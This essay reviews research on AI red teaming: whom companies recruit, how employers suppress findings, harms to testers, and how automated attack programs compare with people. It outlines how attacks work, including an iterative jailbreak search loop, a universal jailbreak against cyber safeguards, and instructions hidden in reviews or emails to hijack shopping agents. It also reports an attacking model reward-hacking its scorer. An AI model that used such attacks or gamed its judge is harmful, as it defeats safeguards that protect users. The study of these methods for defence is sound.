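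Companies can also hire outsiders and give them more time, but these testers usually have to sign confidentiality agreements, which are meant to let the company share unfinished work safely. The agreements could also keep the company from hearing about faults. Singh and colleagues report that some contracted testers often decided not to tell the company about a safety issue because they might want to speak or write about it publicly later and didn't want to break their agreement.

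Paying many people by the task also has drawbacks. Anthropic's researchers found that some crowdworkers wrote a template asking for an insult that began with a given letter and targeted a given group, then repeatedly changed the letter and the group. This was a sensible way to earn money from badly paid work, but it produced many examples of one harm and showed little about what worried the workers themselves.

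### Who counts as an expert?

Some practitioners think companies have become too casual about whom they invite to red team. One AI governance specialist complained to Singh and colleagues that developers were recruiting people "off the street" with no training in testing, and asked why anyone should trust their results. An auditing expert took the opposite view, because she felt that people like her were less representative of a chatbot's users, who can be anyone.

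They are both right, but about different tests. A company needs skilled testers to find out whether a skilled criminal can extract private data, but it needs pensioners to find out whether a chatbot confuses them, though someone with training should still design that test and check the results.

Experts in a particular subject are useful in a third way, since they know which mistakes would matter in practice. A doctor who also works on machine learning told Singh and colleagues that good results on medical exam questions don't reflect how doctors practise medicine. Someone who treats patients may also notice that researchers have set a model a task no doctor needs. Another practitioner joked that customers who had paid a billion dollars for a medical system presumably wouldn't use it to create swear words. He worried more that it would give them wrong advice, which he wasn't qualified to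 recognise.

But experts can't always speak for users. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees worked on an AI system for psychological therapy, and his company had invited psychologists to help train it. They suggested standard psychological questionnaires, which worked well enough in clinics but often confused or dissatisfied users when an AI system sent them. The company shortened the questionnaires because users became impatient. It needed both the psychologists' knowledge of the questionnaires and the users' experience of receiving them from an AI system, especially since a shorter questionnaire may measure distress less accurately.

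Testing with vulnerable people also creates duties towards them. When users showed signs of distress while trying the therapy system, the company offered to talk to them face to face and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. Anyone who wants more teenagers or psychiatric patients in red teaming should plan to provide similar help.

Tests in other languages need similar care. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees ran sessions in Spanish and Basque, but the paper doesn't report the results. A developer could quickly translate an English dataset into Basque, but the tests would then cover only the harms that English speakers had thought of. Basque speakers could suggest others, and would also notice when a translation has turned a dangerous request into nonsense.

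### Would wider definitions make the tests worse?

A researcher could reasonably object that shared datasets let people compare how safe different models are, and that this would be lost if every tester added categories for a particular town, age group or product. The work might also never end, because testers could always try another language or consult another group. One interviewee who had organised competitions admitted that no collection of attacks is representative, since the risks keep changing.

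Wider definitions of harm can also create conflicts, because preventing one harm can cause another. In February 2024, Google's Gemini depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races. Google had been adding hidden diversity terms to users' requests so that, for instance, pictures of chief executives wouldn't all show white men. This made sense for chief executives but not for Nazi-era soldiers. Even with both harms on its list, Google would still have had to decide how to balance them.

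Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend giving testers specific situations, which answers part of the objection. A search for any harmful text a model might produce has no natural end, and a specific situation limits it. At the online shop, for example, testers could play an elderly customer who writes in Spanish about a heater that smells of burning. They could allow six messages and count a failure if the assistant suggests leaving the heater on. With 20 situations, five languages and ten repetitions of each, they would run 1,000 conversations before and after every change to the model.

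This test accounts for context, interaction and users, and it is narrower than a search through all possible prompts. It also allows a fair comparison between two versions of the assistant. It can't show whether the shop's assistant is safer than a therapy chatbot, but a single score for both would mean very little.

Specialist tests can include their own comparisons. In 2023, the RAND Corporation had people play malicious actors planning a biological attack, some with a language model and some without, and compared their plans. The subject is narrow and needs experts, but this design can test how much the model adds to the danger from information already on the internet, which counting how often it answers forbidden questions about biology can't do.

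The objection is stronger against categories that researchers invent after reading the conversations. Two people may sort the same conversations differently, and next year's categories may not match this year's. Researchers can reduce the problem by having a second person sort a sample independently and publishing how often the two agree. They can also use the new categories only to discover harms, then write fixed tests for the ones that matter.

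A developer can use both a shared dataset and its own tests for particular users, running the first to compare models and the second to check its product, and reporting the results separately. It should also give some testers time to work without either, because test situations written in advance may exclude unexpected harms, just as a taxonomy does.

Having users or outside experts help design tests costs more, and the case for spending the money still rests mostly on argument. Both Alvarado Garcia et al. and Ren et al. base their recommendations on interviews, and neither compared ordinary tests with tests designed with this help. A direct trial would give two teams the same model, budget and time, provide outside help to only one, and ask independent judges which findings were worth fixing. The judges would need to include some of the people the model might harm, or the trial would rely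 on the same narrow definition of harm that it was meant to examine.

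## How do employers shape what red teaming can find?

Advice from users and outside experts about where to look does little good if a red team's employer doesn't want to hear the results. A contractor in China told Ren and colleagues that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the blue team win to avoid "a lot of potential trouble later on". If a team takes such a hint, anyone who reads that the defences held will think the system is safer than it is, much as officials did after Blue's arranged victory in Millennium Challenge 2002.

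### Resistance, inertia and "mediocracy"

Ren and colleagues sort these pressures into three "organizational dynamics". They call it "resistance" when testers find a serious flaw and people with authority refuse or delay the changes it requires. Their main case is the team that paused the sensors of a weather-prediction system. The team had earlier made up reports of weather disasters with entertaining details, and the leaders liked these enough to consider using them to promote the product on social media. But the leaders eventually became "furious" and ordered the team to stop attacking. According to the tester, the leaders wanted the blue team to win.

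It isn't clear whose leaders these were. The tester worked for an outside firm, and Ren and colleagues call the angry people "leaders" in one place and "clients" in another. They also don't say whether the sensors were supplying real forecasts at the time. If they were, an order to stop may have been sensible, since even a well-run exercise limits what testers may damage, but wanting the defenders to win is a bad reason to stop an exercise.

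An engineer who tested the virtual fitting room described a milder conflict. Her team flooded the app with commands and tricky questions, and tried it on weak connections. The early results fell short of Apple's App Store standards, which put the company under a lot of pressure. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. The testers had an advantage that the weather team apparently lacked, because Apple could reject the app whatever the director thought of them.

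Inertia means that a red team finds little wrong with an unsafe system because of how the organisation has set up the work. One university researcher said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for the faults that this training suggests, and so walk into the developers' "defense trap". Ren and colleagues also class as inertia the manager's instruction that testers use their imaginations instead of published attacks. The instruction did rule out attacks that testers could have tried, though "inertia" seems an odd name for a demand for novelty.

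Ren and colleagues use "mediocracy" to describe an organisation that knows about harms and is willing to act, but removes only the worst of them. They also write "mediocrity", which is closer to this meaning, since "mediocracy" usually means rule by mediocre people. An engineer at a shopping platform said her company wouldn't be the least compliant, but would "aim to be the second least". She explained that violations were common in the industry, so regulators were unlikely to single her company out, and she thought the safest company would have to give its customers a worse experience.

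Ren and colleagues put the keyword lists under the same heading, including the one that a social media company divided among four testers. These cases fit the definition poorly, because nobody had found a harm and then neglected it. The lists determined beforehand which harms the testers would look for, so other harms would go unreported. This may limit red teaming more than an angry boss does, because testers know about a finding that a boss suppresses and may still tell someone.

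All 17 interviewees worked in China, and some of what they describe depends on that, most obviously the government's role in compiling lists of restricted terms. Employers in other countries also want to launch on time and dislike hearing about problems that are expensive to fix, but the study can't show whether these pressures affect red teaming as much elsewhere, or in the companies that build the leading models. It also doesn't measure how many flaws these pressures hide. Measuring that would require giving the same system to a team under pressure and to an independent team, then comparing their findings.

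### Testing just before release

Eleven interviewees told Ren and colleagues that red teaming started only after developers had built the software, and four said it came just before public release. Practice in large American companies may be more varied. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), an essay by four Microsoft researchers, says that red teaming also happens on a smaller scale throughout development.

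Late testing affects repairs as well as findings. Suppose the online shop plans to launch its assistant on Monday, and on Thursday the testers discover that it can read every customer's record. Restricting its access may mean rewriting and retesting the software, whereas in an afternoon an engineer can add an instruction telling the model not to reveal other people's details. With three days left, the managers will probably choose the instruction. Because the company has already spent money on the existing design, they may also argue that the flaw isn't serious.

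Ren and colleagues, like Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, recommend red teaming throughout development. But their account of inertia suggests that testers who spend a year beside the developers may learn to think like them. Ren and colleagues propose bringing in members of the public for a fresh view. A company could also keep one team with the developers and hire a second team that has never seen the defences to test in the weeks before release.

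None of this lets the testers delay a launch. A software company could follow the navy's submarine programme and have its testers report to someone outside the project who can order changes and whose bonus doesn't depend on the release date.

### When attackers also make the repairs

In several of the organisations Ren and colleagues studied, the same people did both red-team and blue-team work. At the fitting-room company, staff divided the app among themselves and each attacked a part of it. They then worked out together where the faults were and how to fix them.

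This arrangement has advantages. Someone who has just broken a system often has a good idea of how to repair it, and doesn't need to persuade a separate department that the fault exists. It also suits a small company that can't pay for two teams. But people who have to repair whatever they find have a reason to prefer small faults, and to stop looking when they already have enough to do. They also check their own work when they test the repair. No interviewee admitted to any of this, so it is a risk of merged roles rather than a finding. The simplest precaution is for somebody else to repeat the attack after the repair. Only suggesting repairs, as conventional red teams do in their reports, is much less of a problem.

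Separate teams can be badly matched. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. The contractor whose boss wanted the blue team to win said that being outnumbered put his red team under social pressure. His team did somewhat better after it began using ChatGPT to rewrite false stories in bulk, and it eventually led the exercises.

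Ren and colleagues conclude that red teams are consistently small. Most teams in their participant table have ten people or fewer, but one has 50 and another has 20 to 30. A red teamer's seniority may matter more than the size of the team. An intern who thinks the whole architecture is flawed has to convince engineers who designed it and may later decide whether to hire him.

### Who does the distressing work?

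The engineer at the shopping platform also said that most of the people testing AI-generated pornography were men at first. The man who had introduced her to the job, and who resigned before she arrived, told her that looking at the material had affected his sex life. A manager said that the work could harm men's physical health. Managers considered women more "stable" and less likely to quit, and women gradually took over all of the testing. The managers responded to the men's distress by moving them off the work, though it was equally a reason to protect their replacements.

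From this and other interviews, Ren and colleagues argue that red teaming often falls to students, recent graduates and women, who have little authority in their organisations. Several interviewees' accounts support the claim about junior staff, but the claim about women rests mainly on this engineer's account. It agrees with earlier research, reviewed in the paper, which found that managers in technology companies often treat fairness work as a low-status chore and leave it to women and other underrepresented employees.

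Employers have good reason to ask employees to help with tests that concern their own identity. A Black tester, for example, may recognise a racist stereotype that white colleagues miss. But he may then spend his working day getting a machine to insult people like him. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative, though they say it is unclear whether companies rely unfairly on their minority employees. They add that employees may not be able to refuse a request to red team.

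Most of the companies in the Chinese study offered no formal psychological support. One contractor said his company gave some guidance in meetings but left staff to look after their own mental health. A university researcher compared long labelling sessions to taking part in a psychological experiment. The researcher also pointed out that the work is circular, because people label harmful material to train automated tools that are supposed to spare people from labelling it.

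### Lessons from content moderation and other jobs

Gillespie and colleagues see signs that red teaming is developing the way social media content moderation did. By their account, platforms first asked their own engineers and other employees to decide what to remove. These employees often relied on instinct and underestimated harms to women and minorities. The platforms later hired large numbers of outside moderators, and many platforms were slow to help moderators who developed trauma. The essay points out that red teaming has a nearly identical list of harms, that AI companies are shifting work to outside suppliers, often overseas, and that they sometimes repay experts with prestige or free use of a model instead of money.

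Gillespie and colleagues say they did not base their essay on a particular empirical study or on inside information from Microsoft. It is a warning from people who know the history of moderation rather than a survey of red teamers' conditions.

The comparison with content moderators is also imperfect, because moderators review material other people have made, while red teamers have to get a model to make it. To write convincing prompts, a tester may spend hours thinking like a sex trafficker. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor". They worry about moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, or fail to prevent, something they believe is deeply wrong. Most of the nine authors work at Northwestern University, and one, Jina Suh of Microsoft Research, also worked on the essay about moderation. The researchers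 look at how four other professions cope with similar demands.

| Profession | What the work shares with red teaming | Some protections proposed for red teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing cruel or distressed people | Separate accounts for the role, and talks afterwards about how playing it felt |
| Mental health professionals | Facing an endless supply of harms | A varied mix of projects, and reminders of the work's purpose |
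| Conflict photographers | Recording disturbing things in detail | Personal limits on exposure, and staff who know the job well enough to notice distress |
| Content moderators | Reviewing harmful material repeatedly | Paid support from peers, and counsellors who are clearly separate from the employer |

The paper has better evidence that such work can hurt people than that these remedies help. In a survey of 188 content moderators that Pendse and colleagues cite, 93.1 per cent had moderate to severe distress, and those who saw disturbing material more often were more distressed. In an experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a virtual woman when she answered questions wrongly showed signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. They showed some even when they could communicate with her only through text. This makes it plausible that attacking a chatbot could be upsetting, but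 a laboratory session is very different from months of paid work.

There is less direct evidence about red teamers, and it is mixed. Pendse and colleagues report that people interviewed by Zhang and others described guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts, and felt worse about themselves the better they became at the job. The red teamers whom Anthropic asked about their wellbeing felt positive about their tasks, though these crowdworkers may have had shorter and milder assignments. These studies show that red teaming harms some people, but they don't show how many.

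Pendse and colleagues don't test their protections on red teamers, and the results from moderators are hard to interpret. In one study, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, while those who used mental health services weren't significantly better off. Talking may help, or very distressed people may withdraw from their colleagues and go to a counsellor. Some precautions that Gillespie and colleagues mention, such as letting testers refuse a topic or take breaks, are reasonable without a trial. Others need more evidence, including a ritual borrowed from journalists, who imagine putting on a raincoat before they look at traumatic material.

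A company can also offer help that nobody wants to use. Gillespie and colleagues criticise the organisers of the DEF CON competition for inferring that it was safe from the fact that no participant had visited the on-call therapists. Some may have needed help but felt embarrassed to ask for it. Employees may also worry that asking would put their jobs at risk. If a company monitors its testers' moods instead, it may notice distress sooner, but the testers may reasonably see this as surveillance. The company also risks legal liability if the results are bad.

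Better protection might improve the testing too. Pendse and colleagues argue that prolonged stress makes people less creative, so healthier testers may discover more unusual attacks, though they leave this for future research to test. A more obvious problem is that when a tester resigns because he can't bear the material, the company loses what he knew about finding it.

### Confidentiality and narrow scope

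Employers have good reasons for some secrecy. A working jailbreak is dangerous until somebody fixes the weakness, an unreleased product may contain trade secrets, and testers may see customers' private data. But nondisclosure agreements can cover more than these reasons justify, and Singh and colleagues found that they can even lead testers to keep faults from the company. Gillespie and colleagues write that such agreements have also stopped workers from speaking about their working conditions, which makes it harder for testers to organise or to learn that others have the same problems.

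Pendse and colleagues suggest that confidentiality agreements may not cover testers' feelings, so testers from different companies could still meet to talk about the emotional side of the job. Contracts differ, and testers would be wise to read their own first. Employers would do better to write agreements that specify exactly what is secret and for how long, and that leave people free to discuss how the company treats them.

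Employers can also have good reasons for a narrow scope. No company can test everything, and if a government will punish a company whose chatbot uses certain words, the company has to check for those words. Dividing the list among four people helps to ensure that someone checks each part. But it is a mistake to present the result as a test of the chatbot's general safety. Stating the scope in the report lets readers see what the team didn't look for, and does the employer little harm.

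### Who can test without permission?

Researchers outside the companies can try a public chatbot without signing an agreement, but they need an account. A PhD student told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had banned the student's laboratory from its API, the connection through which programs send prompts to a model, for violating the usage terms. The laboratory had to produce and evaluate harmful output for its red teaming.

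This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have described the case differently. To the company, a student collecting jailbreaks can look just like a criminal doing the same. But treating them alike discourages outsiders from studying the models that most people use. The company could approve researchers in advance, but it would then be choosing its own critics, so an outside body could approve them instead.

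Companies do make some of their red-teaming work public. They helped produce about half of the 107 red-teaming datasets and software collections that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identified, with 19 coming from industry alone and 34 from collaborations between industry and universities. But a published dataset reveals little about what happened when a company's own testers found a flaw in its product. Two university researchers in the Chinese study said that red teamers at universities like theirs often tell regulators what they find. Ren and colleagues say companies largely avoid doing this.

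### What developers disclose

Readers can judge a developer's red teaming better if they know who tested the model, for how long, and how much power the testers had to delay its release. Developers publish much of their safety evidence in system cards, which describe a model and how it was tested. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, OpenAI cites "internal and external jailbreak testing". The company also checked that Astra resisted jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and ran new automated attacks.

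The word "external" can describe very different arrangements, though, from a public institute that has several months and chooses its own targets to a contractor given a weekend and a list of targets. It also doesn't imply that the testers could delay a release. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests drawn partly from human red teaming. This is useful evidence of progress, but it doesn't establish that Astra is safe enough to release.

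Outside testers can find serious flaws even when the developer helps set the scope. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards meant to stop an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, from helping with cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many requests. It produced prohibited material for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied.

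OpenAI's choice of queries doesn't weaken this result, because the safeguards failed on the company's own examples. If the safeguards had held, the choice would have mattered much more, since the company might have prepared its defences for just those queries. An employer's limits on a test therefore cast less doubt on the result when testers find a failure than when they find none.

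## Can automated testing do what practitioners mean by red teaming?

A company with few red teamers may hope to automate some of their work. Automated red teaming usually means using one language model to attack another, an approach that Perez, Huang and colleagues introduced in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). This lets a small team try far more attacks than it could write by hand, but whether the team learns more depends on how the software selects each new attack.

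### How a program searches for attacks

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the online shop's assistant will reveal another customer's address. She describes this goal to an attacking model, which writes several prompts. The assistant replies to each one, and a judge scores the replies, for example from 1 to 10. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives them to the attacking model, along with the replies, so that it can write better versions. This repeats until a reply scores high enough or the program runs out of attempts.

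In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call these steps propose, score, select and update. People do much the same when they read a refusal and reword their prompt. The later rounds matter a lot. When Feffer and colleagues sent their attacking model's first drafts straight to the targets, the attacks failed, so they used a program to refine every prompt.

This method suits people who see red teaming as a search, because the program uses the score to decide where to look next. But the score has to distinguish between failures. If the judge only answers yes or no, every failed prompt gets the same score, and the program can only guess what to try next. Nasr and colleagues therefore had another model grade how close each attack had come to working. That grade is an estimate, and the program will follow it even when it is wrong.

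In one of their experiments, the attacking model had to make a protected model answer with a particular phrase, and its score rose with the probability of that phrase. It raised its score by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. This taught the researchers almost nothing about the defence. They call this reward hacking, and they checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited the scoring. Judge errors do more damage in automated red teaming than in ordinary testing, because the attacking program writes more of whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

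The program can also produce many near-copies of one successful attack, since each round starts from the prompts that did best in the last. Some programs therefore keep an archive of varied attacks. The program that Nasr and colleagues used grouped prompts by length and diversity and kept the best in each group. This helps, but length is a crude measure of difference, because a short prompt and a long one may exploit the same weakness.

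*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) criticizes automated methods more broadly for recording which attacks worked but not the conditions that let them work. Its own method looks for those conditions so that each finding shows where a repair is needed. Such findings are closer to what a conventional red team reports.

### What practitioners think of the tools

Most of the red teamers in Ren and colleagues' study hoped for automated support but did not rely on the tools available. One called the tools "not consistent with our needs", another complained of low performance, and a third said they were inaccurate. The paper appeared in November 2025, so these complaints concern tools from that year or earlier.

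The man who checked a social media company's AI-generated comments against a keyword list gave the fullest explanation. He said that recognising harmful content often takes human thinking, and that "robots lack the emotional capacity to understand it". He objected to letting software judge the output, but didn't say it was bad at writing attacks.

Others were happy to let software write them. The contractor whose team used ChatGPT to rewrite false stories had first collected misinformation from the web with a script, but found few convincing examples. ChatGPT could turn one good example into many. A university researcher already used algorithms to generate attack prompts. He wanted tools that could adapt to different settings, and thought experts from many fields would have to write the first examples and principles, because a tool has nothing to learn from in a field where nobody has done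 red teaming.

Ren and colleagues suggest partial automation, in which red teamers still define the harms, adjust the inputs and design the strategy. They also think automated tools could make red teamers' findings more acceptable to their employers. That seems optimistic, because some of those employers reacted angrily to serious flaws, and an employer who dislikes a finding can also blame the tool.

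### Is red teaming still manual?

Inie and colleagues' definition of red teaming includes the word "manual". Records of what people do are a better test of that word than published methods, most of which are automated. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attacks that 1,674 people made on Crucible, a free website with challenges such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Dreadnode, which employs the researchers, runs the site. People used automation in only about 5 per cent of cases, counting each person's work on each challenge as one case.

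These figures cover February 2024 to March 2025, when automating an attack generally meant writing a program. That is no longer always necessary. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* describes a platform whose operator states objectives in ordinary language. In its case study, the platform ran 674 attacks, totaling 7,727 trials, in about three hours, and no person wrote any code. The platform's builders wrote this account, but it suggests that lack of programming skill will keep fewer people from automating their work.

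Defining red teaming as "manual" now seems too narrow. Of the 347 cases on Crucible that involved automation, 187 also included manual sessions. If someone thinks of an approach, has a program try 600 versions of it and then reads the results, most of the interviewees would recognise that as red teaming. But the word "manual" still describes how many people work, and it is a useful reminder that somebody has to choose the approach.

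### People and programs on the same targets

Nasr and colleagues found that people did better than a program, while Mulla and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies measured different things.

Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants attacked agents that were doing simulated office work with tools such as email. They wrote text for an agent to come across during its task, and tried to make it do something its user had not asked for. The researchers also attacked the agents with a program, which made up to 800 attempts at each scenario. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent of them.

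This comparison favours the human participants, because hundreds of them might attempt a scenario, while the program got a single run. The researchers say that results varied a lot between runs, so more runs would probably have helped. But participants did not know which defences they faced, while the program received the detector's confidence score after every attempt against some defences.

Comparing the program with individuals is fairer, but only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the program, and the other two did worse than the program. The six-point difference is only about two scenarios, so the study can't show that a skilled person is better than the program. The crowd did find attacks that one run of the program missed.

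The choice of success rate matters here too. People would seem to have failed against one of the defences if we counted attempts instead of scenarios, because no more than 2.4 per cent of their submissions succeeded on any model. The prizes also affected what people submitted. Each challenge offered $200 for the shortest successful prompt, which gave participants a reason to keep trimming a prompt that already worked, so people too can produce near-copies for a score.

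Mulla and colleagues found that people who used any automation eventually solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges they attempted, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked only by hand. Automation did better on most of the 30 challenges.

| | Nasr and colleagues | Mulla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 29 scenarios with tool-using agents | 30 challenges on a public website |
| Automated side | One run of the researchers' program, with up to 800 attempts | Any work in which a user automated at least some attempts |
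| Human side | A prize competition | Users who worked only by hand |
| What counts as one success | A solved scenario | One user solving one challenge |
| Automated result | 69 per cent | 69.5 per cent |
| Human result | 100 per cent together; 75 per cent for the best individual | 47.6 per cent |

Crucible users chose their own methods. Those who can automate an attack probably know more about language models to begin with, which would make automation look more effective than it is. But people also tend to automate only after failing to solve a challenge by hand, which would make automation look less effective. The researchers discuss the second problem, but the data can't show which effect is larger.

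They also had to infer from the timing, number and content of messages whether a session was automated, and they admit that they probably misclassified some manual sessions. They report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The first average can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain almost twice as many attempts as the whole dataset.

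Two examples from Mulla and colleagues are more informative than their averages. In one challenge, a chatbot had access to a database with a hidden table. An automated session got the table's contents with a slightly misspelled request after 613 failed attempts, more than most people would have made. In another challenge, someone working by hand got a chatbot to reveal a secret on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a riddle. They recommend that people find promising ideas and programs try variations on them. Their figures don't obviously support this, since purely automated work succeeded in 76.9 per cent of cases and mixed work in 63.1 per cent. But people may have mixed methods on the challenges they found hardest.

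Both studies used models that are now out of date, and attacking models have since improved. When Feffer and colleagues replaced their small attacking model with a leading commercial one, attacks succeeded more often overall. Nasr and colleagues' program relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so such programs may now exceed its 69 per cent.

### When the target can act

If the online shop lets its assistant issue refunds and send emails, a red team has more to attack. The assistant may read product reviews, delivery notes and messages from suppliers, and an attacker can hide instructions in any of them without talking to the assistant. The testers therefore have to decide which of these an attacker could realistically change. They also have to include the payment and email systems in the test, because the damage would happen there.

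Success is often easier to recognise in an attack on an agent than in a conversation. A program can check the account to see whether the refund went through. Even so, Nasr and colleagues found that their automatic checks sometimes failed, and had people decide when participants appealed. Participants had to get the agent to finish the user's task as well as the attacker's, but the main results count an attack as successful even if the user's task failed. The stricter rule is more realistic for a criminal who doesn't want anyone to notice the attack.

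The rules of engagement also matter more, because the test can do harm. A program that makes 800 attempts could trigger hundreds of real refunds before anyone stops it. The shop could test a copy of its systems with dummy customers and no real money, but the copy may not have the same permissions as the live system. If the shop tests the live system, it needs a limit on refunds, a list of accounts the program may touch, and someone who can shut the program down.

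The attacking model may have tools too. Testers often tell it that no ethical limits apply, which may be acceptable when it can only write prompts. If it can also run software or send messages, testers should restrict its accounts and network access, because it might ignore a written rule.

*AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes an automated test of seven agent systems: two general agents (OpenClaw and Nanobot), three that put more emphasis on security (NemoClaw, SeClaw and ZeroClaw) and two coding agents (OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code). The targets are whole agent systems, so the results depend on the software around each model as well as on the model. A single model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, generated the scenarios, turned them into test cases and probed the systems. This saves a lot of work, but a danger that DeepSeek-V4-Pro fails to identify will be missing from every stage.

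The researchers then froze some of the cases that the system had generated into a benchmark, so that every agent would face the same attacks. This makes the comparison fairer, but it removes the part of the process that most resembles red teaming. Nasr and colleagues found that only 2 per cent of a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against one model trained to resist prompt injection, but 96 per cent succeeded when their program could adapt its attacks to the model. A frozen set can show whether a known weakness has come back, but it is poor evidence that an agent would resist an attacker who keeps trying.

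### New harms, severity and context

Programs are better than people at running many tests and repeating them. They can also test for known categories of harm, if someone has checked the automated judge's accuracy. Retrying earlier jailbreaks, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, suits automation because a program can rerun the same prompts after every change to a model.

It is harder to say whether programs can find new kinds of harm. Older automated tools often worked through a fixed list of goals, but *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a model that can pursue new attack goals stated in ordinary words. *AutoRedClaw* goes further by having a model invent the scenarios. Programs can therefore look for harms that people have not already listed, but none of these papers tests whether the harms they invent would matter to a frightened pensioner or people in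 a small town in India.

When people do choose the harm, their choice has a large effect on how often attacks succeed. Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions altered the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of target model. On the best-defended of their five main targets, about 14 per cent of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, but 5 per cent did when they named a particular poison. A team that tested only the poison might have thought the model much safer than it was.

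Automated testing makes severity hard to judge because it can produce more findings than anyone has time to read. The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* automatically classified 232 of its findings as critical. An expert who spent five minutes on each would need more than 19 hours to check what the platform produced in three hours. If she skipped most of them, their severity would rest on the platform's classification alone. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* also relies on automated scoring. It concedes that human evaluation would have been preferable, and that for some of the new goals only a specialist could tell whether a violation was actually harmful.

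Automation can spare testers from writing disturbing material, but they may still have to read it. Feffer and colleagues used programs for both the attacks and the scoring, but they still had to read stories about murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output.

Lack of context may be the easiest of these problems to reduce, because people can give a program more information. Against one defence, the program that Nasr and colleagues used succeeded in 76 per cent of cases without information about how the defence worked, and in 95 per cent with it. A shop could give its program details of what the assistant can read, who its customers are and how a mistake would harm them. But someone has to know which facts matter. The contractor who learned that elderly people stop trusting weather alerts after one false warning found this out from a survey of users, and a program that attacked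 only the alert system could not have discovered it.
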